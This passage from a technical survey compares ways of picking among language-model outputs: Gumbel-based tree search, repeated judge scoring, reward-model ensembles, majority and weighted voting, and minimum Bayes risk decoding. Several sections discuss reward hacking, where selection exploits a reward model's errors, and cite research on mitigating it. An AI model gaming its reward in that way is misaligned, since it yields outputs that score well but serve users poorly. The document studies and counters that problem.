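Although visit counts approximate the regularised policy, Grill and colleagues found that computing this policy directly worked better in short searches. They give several reasons. Visit counts lag behind values when the search discovers something new, as in the late refutation described earlier. Counts are also coarse, since after five simulations a move's share can only be a multiple of one fifth. And because AlphaZero trains its network to predict the visit shares, a good move that receives no visits has a training target of zero.

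Grill and colleagues tested the idea in a reduced version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using the computed policy throughout gave clearly higher scores than ordinary MuZero at five simulations per move. The scores were comparable at about 24 simulations, and the computed policy was only slightly ahead at 50. They had tuned the settings for ordinary MuZero on this game, so the comparison doesn't favour their version.

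At five simulations, most of the improvement came from training the network on the computed policy. At 50, the main benefit came from using the policy to select moves inside the tree, and using it to choose the move actually played made no noticeable difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using visit counts as training targets than against using them to choose moves in a finished program.

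*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, by Danihelka and colleagues, gives an example in which a short search does worse than no search. Three moves have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior has an expected value of 0.2. If the program has two simulations and uses them on the two most likely moves, it never examines the third move and gets 0.

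Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, avoids this by adding a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each prior. It then examines the moves with the highest sums, which is equivalent to drawing moves from the prior without repeats. In the example, two draws include the good move about 49% of the time, so picking the better of the two has an expected value of 0.49. The program makes its final choice by the highest value of

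g(a) + ln P(a) + (50 + N_max) · Q(a),

where N_max is the visit count of the most visited move. They proved that if the values are exact, the expected value of this choice is never lower than that of the prior policy. The proof requires the program to use the same g(a) when it picks candidates and when it makes the final choice.

This rule relies on values much sooner than choosing by visit count does. In the earlier example with moves a and b, a's higher prior gives it an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points. b's value is higher by 0.1, which gives it an advantage of at least 5 points, so without the random term, b wins as soon as the program has evaluated both moves. Under PUCT, b needs about 60 simulations to gain the most visits.

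In tests on 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move in training but allowed 800 in evaluation. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on the full-size board, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero. The Gumbel version also changed other parts of the search and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of how the final move is chosen. Visit counts were still useful during training, when both programs benefited from choosing moves in proportion to visits because this gave them more varied games.

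The prior still matters in the Gumbel rule. When Danihelka and colleagues increased the weight on values until the prior had almost no influence, performance fell in Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the program can't observe everything relevant.

Values also bring back the problem of lucky scores. Suppose a has a prior of 0.95 and a mean of 0.5 over 99 visits, while b has a prior of 0.05. The last simulation tries b for the first time and returns 1.0. With λ = 0.1, the regularised policy then gives b a probability of 81%, although b has only 1% of the visits. The policy gives both means equal weight regardless of their visit counts, so only the prior limits b's probability. This problem is smaller with a value network than with random playouts, because a network's scores usually contain less independent noise.

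Frankston and Howard go further and use the computed policy at every position in the tree. Their program, RMCTS, distributes simulations in advance according to the prior policy, then works back from the ends of the tree, weighting each move's value by its probability under the regularised policy rather than by its share of visits. In their example, one move leads to a guaranteed value of 1, and the other leads to a choice between −3 and 2. With equal visits, an ordinary mean would value that choice at −0.5. With the same visits, RMCTS values it at about 1.98, because it gives almost all the weight to the move worth 2.

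The simulations don't depend on earlier results, so the program can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. In Othello, a search of one position with 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. When the program searched 64 positions at once, the time per position fell from 27 to 4.2 milliseconds. Frankston and Howard acknowledge that a search with a tree fixed in advance can't concentrate on moves that turn out well. They report that the speed more than makes up for this in training, where RMCTS produced networks of similar quality in about a third of the time.

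## Scoring each response more than once

Averaging is the easiest part of tree search to add to best-of-n. A program can collect several scores for each response and return the response with the highest mean. Averaging only reduces errors that change from one score to the next, so the benefit depends on where the scores come from.

| What the program averages | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
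| several judgments of one response by the same model | the judge's sampled reasoning and verdict | the response and the judge |
| scores of one response from several reward models | the random seeds used in training the models | the response and, usually, the training data |
| scores of several continuations of one opening | the rest of the response | the opening and the reward model |

A deterministic reward model gives a response the same score every time, but it can still be used in an ensemble or to score different continuations.

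### Repeated judgments

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes an assessment of a response and ends with a score or verdict. Because the program samples this text, a second run can give a different result. Suppose seven of eight responses are equally good and the eighth is better by one standard deviation of the judge's noise. If the noise is independent, the best response gets the top score about 39% of the time when each response is judged once, and the top mean score about 63% of the time when each is judged three times. The gain is smaller if the judge repeats its errors, as the formula for correlated errors implies.

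*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured the effect on 1,753 questions with four responses each, one of them known to be the best. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10, without extended reasoning. Costs in the table are relative to having GPT-5.4 score each response once.

| Judge | Judgments per response | Best response chosen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
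| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 |

Eight judgments cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once. For about the price of one judgment from the large GPT model, a developer can buy eight from the small one and get better choices. Three judgments gave about 70% of the gain from eight. Averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, where a model should always produce the same text. The judge's output must therefore still have varied.

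Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie as a wrong choice, and GPT-5.4's tie rate fell from 20.4% with one judgment to 4.5% with eight. By subtraction, the model chose a wrong response outright in 7.9% of cases with one judgment and 14.0% with eight. Averaging turned many ties into decisions, and roughly three in five of those decisions were right. If every tie was between the best response and one other, a program that broke ties at random would reach about 82% accuracy with one judgment and 84% with eight, so its gain from averaging could be as small as two points.

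Ties are common when a judge uses a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports ties in 67% of pairs in a best-of-4 test on 5,000 prompts. Choosing responses by single scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. When the judge instead compared two responses directly, in a best-of-2 test, this figure rose from 21% to 61%. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore consider asking the judge for comparisons instead of more scores.

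A finer scale also helps with accepting or rejecting responses. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests in which a model checked proofs and was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught.

| Test | One judgment | Vote of 16 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 38.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% |
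| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 35.9% |

A single yes-or-no verdict gives the developer only one cut-off. If it rejects too many valid proofs, the developer can only accept everything instead, which explains the zeros. With 16 verdicts, the developer can require, say, 12 rejections before discarding a proof. Each test contains only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one or two mistakes and the percentages are rough.

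*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two other ways of combining judgments. The strict rule rejects a response if any judgment is negative, and the lenient rule rejects it only if all are. Suppose a judge accepts correct responses 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, and judges each response four times independently.

| Rule | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
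|---|---|---|
| one judgment | 90% | 30% |
| reject if any of four rejects | 66% | 0.8% |
| accept if at least three of four accept | 95% | 8% |
| reject only if all four reject | 99.99% | 76% |

Only the rule that requires three acceptances improves on a single judgment in both columns.

More judgments eventually stop helping. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a judge for competition mathematics and took majority votes over its verdicts. On problems from AIME 2024, a contest for strong secondary-school students, the judge's accuracy rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% as the number of verdicts grew to 64, then levelled off. On AIME 2025 it levelled off at about 96%. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining mistakes to the model's bias. When they used the judge to choose among 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, with 64 verdicts on each solution, it chose a correct answer for 83.3% of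 the problems, although 93.3% had at least one correct solution. The three problems where it missed an available correct solution all required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model from which they had trained the judge.

### More judgments or more responses

A program could spend the compute for each judgment on writing more responses instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the total cost of S responses with V judgments each as

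S · (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a judgment relative to a response. Their trained judge wrote judgments up to twice as long as the solutions, so they set λ = 2. With 32 judgments, each response then costs 65 times as much as it would without any.

They compared averaged judgments with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. Judging looked far better when both methods used the same number of responses, but at equal compute it did worse until the budget was large. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 mathematics problems, judging needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, judging needed four times as much compute to match voting on AIME 2025 and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%.

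Judging helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement over voting reached 30%. The quality of the judge also mattered. A Llama model trained for the task needed up to 16 times less compute than one without that training to get the same result. Newer judges may therefore break even sooner, but these multiples are large enough to matter when someone reports results per response instead of per unit of compute.

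Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing budget between responses and judgments. The best number of responses grew as the budget to the power of 0.57, and the best number of judgments per response as the budget to the power of 0.39. With a budget 100 times larger, the best split would have about 14 times as many responses and six times as many judgments of each. Shi and Jin likewise found that the number of solutions should increase more often than the number of judgments, because correct answers to hard problems are rare and judging can't help if none of the solutions is correct.

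On open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that enlarging the pool still improved results at 40 responses. Using a judge to select the response raised the average score over a single response by 7.8 points when n was 4 and by 17.2 points when n was 40. An independent, larger language model graded the results, but it belonged to the same family as one of the two judges, so it may favor some of the same kinds of responses.

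### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble applies several reward models to the same response. If R₁, …, R_k are the scores from k models, the usual ways of combining them are

- the mean, (1/k) Σ Rᵢ;
- the minimum, min Rᵢ;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, mean(R) − λ · variance(R).

The choice of rule can change the winner. In the next table, five reward models score three responses and λ is 0.5.

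| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.28 |

The mean selects the first response because of one extreme score. The minimum selects the second, although four of the five models score the third higher. The penalty selects the third. It lowers a response's score when the models disagree, much as a lower confidence bound in tree search lowers the value of an uncertain move.

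The first systematic tests of these rules for language models date from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data with different random seeds and ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses. With correct training labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the gain was up to about 75%.

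With the reversed labels, Coste and colleagues still saw the gold score decline at large n when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. They explain that a mean can't stop a program from exploiting one model that greatly overrates a response. But both the labels and the final grades came from the gold model, so this result doesn't establish that the penalty prevents reward hacking as judged by people.

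Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models mostly on human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 responses to a prompt, their top-ranked responses differed more than half the time in the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

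Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and that both beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues had used the weaker kind, in which all members start from the same pretrained model. Even the better ensembles still allowed some reward hacking because their members shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the minimum score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

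Eisenstein and colleagues also identified a problem with the minimum and the median. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for that prompt can all be shifted by any constant. This doesn't affect the ranking by the mean, because every response's mean shifts by the same amount. But if one model's constant is very low, the minimum is just that model's score. They added a training term that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero, which puts the models on a common scale.

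Running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute by adding three small output layers to one shared network. A language model trained with this network achieved gold scores similar to those of one trained with three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other methods, which train small add-on modules for one network or average the parameters of several reward models into one.

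Yu and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a penalty based on a single reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, so that a large prediction error marks a response as unusual. They then subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. With 512 responses per question, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. But on BigBench-Hard, ranking by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so including the reward model's score made the choice worse. The penalty can help even when the reward model is deterministic, because the prediction error adds information that scoring the same response again would not.

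### Averaging over continuations

A program can also write several openings for a response, complete each one in several ways and use the average score of the completed versions as the opening's value. For example, it might write four openings and complete each in four ways. It keeps the opening with the highest average, writes several possible next parts and repeats the process until the response is finished. This resembles random playouts in Go, with the language model choosing the moves.

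| Opening | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 4, 3, 4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 6, 7 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2, 7, 3, 4 | 7 | 4.0 |

Best-of-16 returns the response that scored 9, while averaging keeps the second opening. Averaging avoids a bad choice if the 9 was a scoring error, but discards the best response if the 9 was accurate. The table doesn't show which is true, because the spread within a row combines scoring errors with real differences between the responses. A judge that samples its verdicts could score the response that got the 9 several more times, which would show whether the score was a fluke.

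The average measures how good an opening is when the model continues it in a typical way, but when a program can choose among continuations, the quality of the best ones matters. Suppose the quality of continuations is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 after one opening, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 after another. A single continuation is better on average after the second opening, but the best of four, chosen by an exact evaluator, averages 7.1 after the first opening and 6.5 after the second. Tree search has the same problem when a position has one good move and many bad ones, but the problem shrinks as the search gradually shifts its visits to the good move. When every opening gets the same number of continuations, there is no such shift, so the problem doesn't shrink.

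This method produces different scores even with a deterministic reward model, unlike scoring one text repeatedly. But the errors in these scores are still correlated. For instance, if the reward model overrates confident introductions, it overrates every continuation of such an introduction by the same amount.

The method also generates a lot of text. If a response has five equal parts and the program writes four candidates at each step and four continuations of each candidate, it generates as much text as best-of-n would with 36 complete responses to choose from. Beam search, which *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also considers, avoids the continuations by having a judge score the partial response directly. This requires less text, but the judge has to predict how the response will turn out.

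### Giving more judgments to the better responses

Judging every response the same number of times wastes effort on responses that already look poor. Sequential Halving repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates, and it works for a pool of finished responses as well as for moves at the root of a tree. In the version in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026), each round gets an equal share of the budget, and responses keep their scores from earlier rounds.

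With eight responses and 24 judgments, there are three rounds of eight judgments each.

| Round | Responses left | New judgments of each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

If the noise in a single judgment has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in each finalist's mean score, taken over seven judgments, has a standard deviation of 0.38. With three judgments for every response, it would be 0.58. The counts also become informative, since a response with seven judgments has survived two cuts, but they can't be used to choose between the finalists because both have seven.

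The main risk is that halving removes the best response in the first round, when each response has only one score. In the earlier example, where one response is better than seven equal ones by one standard deviation of the noise, this happens about 18% of the time. Halving helps most when many responses are clearly bad. Judging a bad response uses only compute, as in the setting that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, so the program can make the first round more thorough.

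Sequential Halving requires a budget set in advance. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a version for programs that may have to stop at any time. This version runs Sequential Halving with the smallest possible budget, then repeats it, including all earlier results in the averages.

With a yes-or-no judge, an even simpler way to get unequal counts is to stop checking a response at its first rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the expected number of checks. With a limit of four checks and the acceptance rates used above (90% for correct responses, 30% for wrong ones), a correct response gets 3.4 checks on average and a wrong one gets 1.4. The program accepts the same responses as it would if it always ran all four checks and required every one to pass.

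Other methods allocate judgments according to how uncertain the scores are. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more judgments to responses whose scores vary widely, to keep the largest error in any response's score small. This goal differs from finding the best response, because a poor response with erratic scores may receive many judgments without any chance of winning. Lail and Markham used the variance of a small judge's scores to decide how many judgments to request from a large one. This reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, which was worse than eight judgments from the small model at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

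*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) chooses each check by how much it is likely to improve the final selection relative to the resources it uses. After every result, the program updates its estimates for all the responses, and it stops when no remaining check is worth the resources. A check that couldn't change which response is selected has no value under this rule, even if the score is very uncertain.

Such rules depend on how the program models its uncertainty. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested adaptive judging on 100 prompt–response pairs to count how many the judge would usually give top marks. It reports that, with a suitable statistical model, the program matched the final accuracy of judging every pair equally often while using 81 to 88% fewer judgments. With a less suitable model, its 90% intervals contained the right count only 13 to 23% of the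 time. The experiment simulated judgments from the judges' score probabilities, so it doesn't show how well the method works on written assessments.

A program can also score the whole pool with a lightweight reward model and save a more resource-intensive verifier for the highest-ranked responses. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that the best policy is to verify a response only when its chance of passing is high enough to justify the resources. Its practical method enlarges the pool step by step and verifies from the top of the ranking. The proof assumes that higher-scoring responses are more likely to pass. If reward hacking makes the highest-scoring responses worse than those below them, the program would verify the worse responses first.

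## Voting among responses as a substitute for visit counts

Best-of-n scores each response once, so it has no visit counts to compare. But 16 responses to a mathematics problem may contain only three different final answers, and a program can count the responses that give each answer.

### Majority and weighted voting

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among n responses. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 under the name self-consistency. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues explain in *Majority of the Bests* (2025) that it works because a model that usually fails on a hard problem may still give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and four wrong answers have 15% each, a single response is wrong 60% of the time, but the most common answer among many responses is almost always right.

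Weighted majority voting also uses an evaluator. It adds up the scores of all responses that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

total(a) = Σ sᵢ = N(a) · (mean score of a),

where the sum covers the N(a) responses that give answer a. Suppose 16 responses contain three answers, and the single response that gives A has the highest score of all.

| Answer | Responses | Mean score | Total |
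|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 6 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| C | 9 | 0.30 | 2.7 |

Best-of-n returns A, majority voting returns C and weighted voting returns B. Weighted voting compares the total score of each answer, which is the same quantity as W in tree search, the sum of all evaluations beneath a move. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score would also return A, just as choosing the move with the highest mean value can favor a move with a single lucky visit.

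The result of weighted voting depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding 1 to every score in the table changes the totals to 1.95, 10.2 and 11.7, and C wins. The larger the constant, the closer the method comes to an ordinary majority vote. If the scores are negative, each additional response lowers its answer's total. Training a reward model on comparisons leaves this constant arbitrary, so a developer should convert the model's scores to a fixed scale, such as estimated probabilities that the answer is right, before adding them up.

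The model that generates the responses can also supply the weights. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a language model to score its own responses and reports that these scores improve voting on two sets of mathematics problems. *RoBoN* (2025) samples from several language models and ranks the responses by a mixture of reward and agreement with other responses, which places it between best-of-n and majority voting.

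### How votes differ from visits

An answer's votes depend only on how often the base model gives it, while a move's visits also depend on the values the search finds. Suppose a tree search treated A, B and C as moves, used their shares of the 16 responses as its prior policy, and kept finding the mean values in the table. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the regularised policy described earlier would give A about 77% of the visits and C about 9%. The extra visits would show whether A's score of 0.95 was a fluke, but under majority voting A gets one vote in 16 either way.

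A vote therefore repeats the base model's common mistakes, and more responses make this more certain. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved that if some wrong answer has a higher probability p_w than the right answer's p_r, the chance that a majority vote over n responses is right is at most

exp( −n (√p_w − √p_r)² ).

With p_w = 0.4 and p_r = 0.3, this limit is 49% for 100 responses and less than 0.1% for 1,000. If the right answer is the most probable one, the chance of a correct vote approaches 100% as n grows.

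On difficult questions, the right answer is often among the responses but outvoted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed responses to 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly weak model. As the number of responses grew, the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. A single response was right 27% of the time on average, but the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A few correct responses can't win a majority vote on such a problem, but an accurate evaluator could find them.

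A smaller sample may not contain the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models. Majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the sample contained the right answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect evaluator could not have corrected the other 57% of mistakes.

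Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes by generating eight additional attempts and replacing the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. Eight more responses from the same model rarely changed the answer, and never did when seven had to agree, because the new responses repeated the model's consistent mistakes. Running eight programs written by the model worked better. When six programs had to agree, this corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases without overturning any correct ones. Attempts by a more accurate model corrected up to 9 votes per 100, but combining them with the original votes was not clearly better than using the more accurate model alone.

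Votes can also serve as the evaluator within a tree search. In *Socratic-MCTS* (Acuna, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model breaks a question about an image into smaller questions. At each node it completes the reasoning eight times, and agreement among the answers helps determine where the search goes next. This raised accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions from many university subjects, from 51.7% to 53.7%. The search uses values to choose which nodes to visit, but those values come from the model's agreement with itself, so it can still favor nodes where the model consistently makes the same mistake. Acuna and colleagues report that the models tended to be overconfident.

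### When best-of-n beats the vote

Whether an evaluator chooses better than a vote depends on how often the base model gives the right answer and how reliable the evaluator is. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones, and the program returns a random accepted response. With many responses, the program's accuracy approaches the share of accepted responses that are right, according to Iyengar's formula for this rule.

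| Right answer's probability | Most common wrong answer's probability | Majority vote, many responses | Verifier, many responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 67% |
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 96% |

On the first question, the verifier makes up for the base model's weakness. On the second, the vote is already right, so the verifier's occasional mistakes only reduce accuracy.

When n is large, best-of-n depends instead on the quality of the highest-scoring responses. Nguyen and colleagues give a simple case in which wrong responses come to have the highest scores. If the scores for each answer are normally distributed, then as n grows, best-of-n eventually returns the answer whose scores vary most, however low their average. Suppose scores for the right answer have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for a wrong answer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.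 With 1,000 responses for each answer, the top scores average about 5.2 for the right answer and 4.9 for the wrong one. With 100,000 each, they average about 6.4 and 6.6, so the wrong answer usually wins.

Weighted voting doesn't have this problem. With many responses, it returns the answer with the highest product of probability and mean score. A right answer that is half as common as a wrong one therefore needs more than twice its mean score to win.

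*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained verifier with majority voting, using 32 responses per question. It leaves out questions where the responses were all right or all wrong. The table covers the questions where most responses were right. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Questions | Majority vote | Verifier |
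|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% |

Majority voting was right on about 75% of all questions in each test, which implies that it was right on roughly 39% of the remaining Countdown questions and 18% of the remaining GSM8K questions. An evaluator has the most room to help on these remaining questions.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared best-of-n with both kinds of voting at n = 128. The next table shows their accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B with GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The last two tests are from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

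| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 |
| GSM8K | 80.95 | 80.40 | 81.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.70 | 76.20 | 54.90 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.10 | 65.60 | 64.35 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.00 | 52.50 | 53.10 |

Best-of-n beat majority voting on three of the five tests, but by at most 1.5 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. Weighted voting did best on three tests but very badly on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Negative scores could cause a drop like this because they count against the most common answer.

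Changing the reward model from ArmoRM to GRM raised best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.75 to 5.1 points for all three base models. Majority voting ignores scores, so its results stayed the same. For Gemma2-9B, the change put best-of-n ahead of majority voting, at 54.95% against 52.90%. For Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-n improved from 51.55% to 56.65% but remained behind majority voting at 60.65%.

### Combining top scores with votes

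Rakhsha and colleagues' method, Majority-of-the-Bests, takes a vote among many runs of best-of-n. To avoid generating more text, it draws thousands of small random samples from the existing responses, with repeats allowed. It picks the highest-scoring response in each sample and returns the most common answer among those picks.

In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose every response that gives B scores higher than every response that gives C. In samples of four, A wins 23% of the time, B 67% and C 10%, so the method returns B. In samples of 16, A would win 64% of the time, because its one response would usually be included. The samples therefore have to be much smaller than the full set of n responses. Rakhsha and colleagues either use samples of about √n responses or choose the size automatically.

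Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations of test, base model and reward model. For Qwen2.5-3B with GRM on MATH-500, it reached 69.95%, compared with 67.45% for weighted voting. It helped most where the base model and reward model together made the right answer the most likely winner, but not a nearly certain one. Small samples did the most harm where the reward model was accurate and the base model was weak, because best-of-n can then find a rare right answer by searching all 128 responses.

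In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead discard every answer that appears in less than a set share of the responses, then return the remaining answer with the highest mean score. On MATH-500, with 500 responses per question, this reached 87.4% at the best threshold they tried, compared with 86.4% for majority voting and 83.6% for best-of-n. They proved that, with a suitable threshold, the method keeps its worst-case guarantee as n grows, which best-of-n does not.

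### Weighted votes over parallel searches

In *KARL* (March 2026), researchers at Databricks trained a language model to answer questions by searching through documents, and compared the three rules on this task, which takes much longer than a mathematics problem. In one of their tests, BrowseComp-Plus, the model must find a single person, place or other item that meets several conditions, with the evidence spread over about 100,000 web documents. The answers are short enough for a program to recognise when two searches have found the same one.

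The researchers trained a second, smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the evaluator, to predict from an unfinished search whether the final answer would be right. At every step, the searching model wrote two candidate next steps, and the program kept the one with the higher predicted chance of success. This continued until the model gave an answer. The program ran up to 17 of these searches in parallel and chose among their final answers by majority voting, weighted voting or best-of-n. The last two used the evaluator's predictions as scores.

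Weighted voting over 17 searches answered 70.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for a single ordinary run without the evaluator. Weighted voting also did better than majority voting and best-of-n, whose results *KARL* plots as curves. The advantage over majority voting suggests that the evaluator's scores contained useful information, and the advantage over best-of-n suggests that agreement between searches added more. But the test had only 230 questions, so the standard error of the 70.4% is about 3 points, and small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

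The improvement of 10.8 points over a single run also has several causes. The program wrote two candidates for each step of 17 searches, which takes roughly 34 times as much generation as one ordinary run of the same length. Part of the gain may come from better steps within each search rather than from the final vote. The evaluator both guided the searches and scored the final answers, which may have put best-of-n at a disadvantage. If it overrates a certain kind of evidence, it can steer a search towards a wrong answer and then give that answer the highest score.

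### Responses without repeated answers

Voting requires a way to decide when two responses agree. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and fairly easy for mathematics, where Di and colleagues used a program that treats equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer. Essays and summaries almost never match word for word, so every response would get one vote.

Even short answers can split the vote if a question has several correct ones. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyses a case in which m valid answers share a total probability ρ equally and a single wrong answer has the remaining 1 − ρ. The wrong answer is the most likely one whenever m > ρ/(1 − ρ). For instance, if ρ is 70% and there are four valid answers, each has a probability of 17.5% and the wrong one has 30%. With enough responses, voting almost always returns the wrong answer. Best-of-n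 needs only one valid response if its evaluator always ranks valid answers above wrong ones, and in this example five responses include at least one valid answer 99.8% of the time.

Grouping responses by meaning can recombine some of these votes. A program can ask a language model whether each of two responses follows from the other, group them if both do, and then count the responses in each group or add up their scores as before. This works when responses make the same claim in different words, but not when they are correct in different ways, as in the example with four valid answers. A strict comparison leaves most long responses in groups of their own because each contains some detail that the others lack, while a loose one may group a right response with one that differs only in an important number.

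Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method long used in machine translation, avoids strict groups. It measures how similar each response is to the others and returns the one with the highest average:

ŷ = argmax (1/n) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), taken over i = 1, …, n,

where u is a measure of similarity, such as the number of shared phrases or a neural network's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. Here are invented similarities for four summaries of the same article. The average leaves out each summary's similarity to itself, which is the same for all four.

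| Summary | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.23 |

The method returns the first summary, although no two summaries are identical. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the average is an answer's share of the responses, and the method is majority voting. A developer can also multiply each u(yᵢ, yⱼ) by the score of response j, which gives weighted voting in the same special case. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 measurements, or 120 for 16 responses and 8,128 for 128.

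Like a vote, minimum Bayes risk decoding favours what the base model usually writes. If three of the four summaries repeat the same false claim, the method will probably return one of them. If the fourth summary is unusual because it is much better, the method rejects it. The similarity measure also introduces errors. For example, two sentences that differ only in the word "not" share nearly all their phrases but mean opposite things.

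*KARL* uses another approach for tasks such as writing reports from medical papers. After several independent runs, the same model reads all the final answers, searches for more evidence if necessary and writes a new answer. On questions about a company's internal notes, the new answer was better than any of the five it was based on 23.7% of the time, which is impossible with voting or best-of-n. The method also works for short answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, combining 20 runs raised the score of a closely related version of the searching model from 58.5% to 69.5%, almost the same improvement as with the evaluator and weighted voting. Across the tests, the gains became smaller beyond about 15 runs. *KARL* suggests that additional runs then seldom find better answers and that the model has too much text to read.

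## Tree search on language models: backup rules, counts and results

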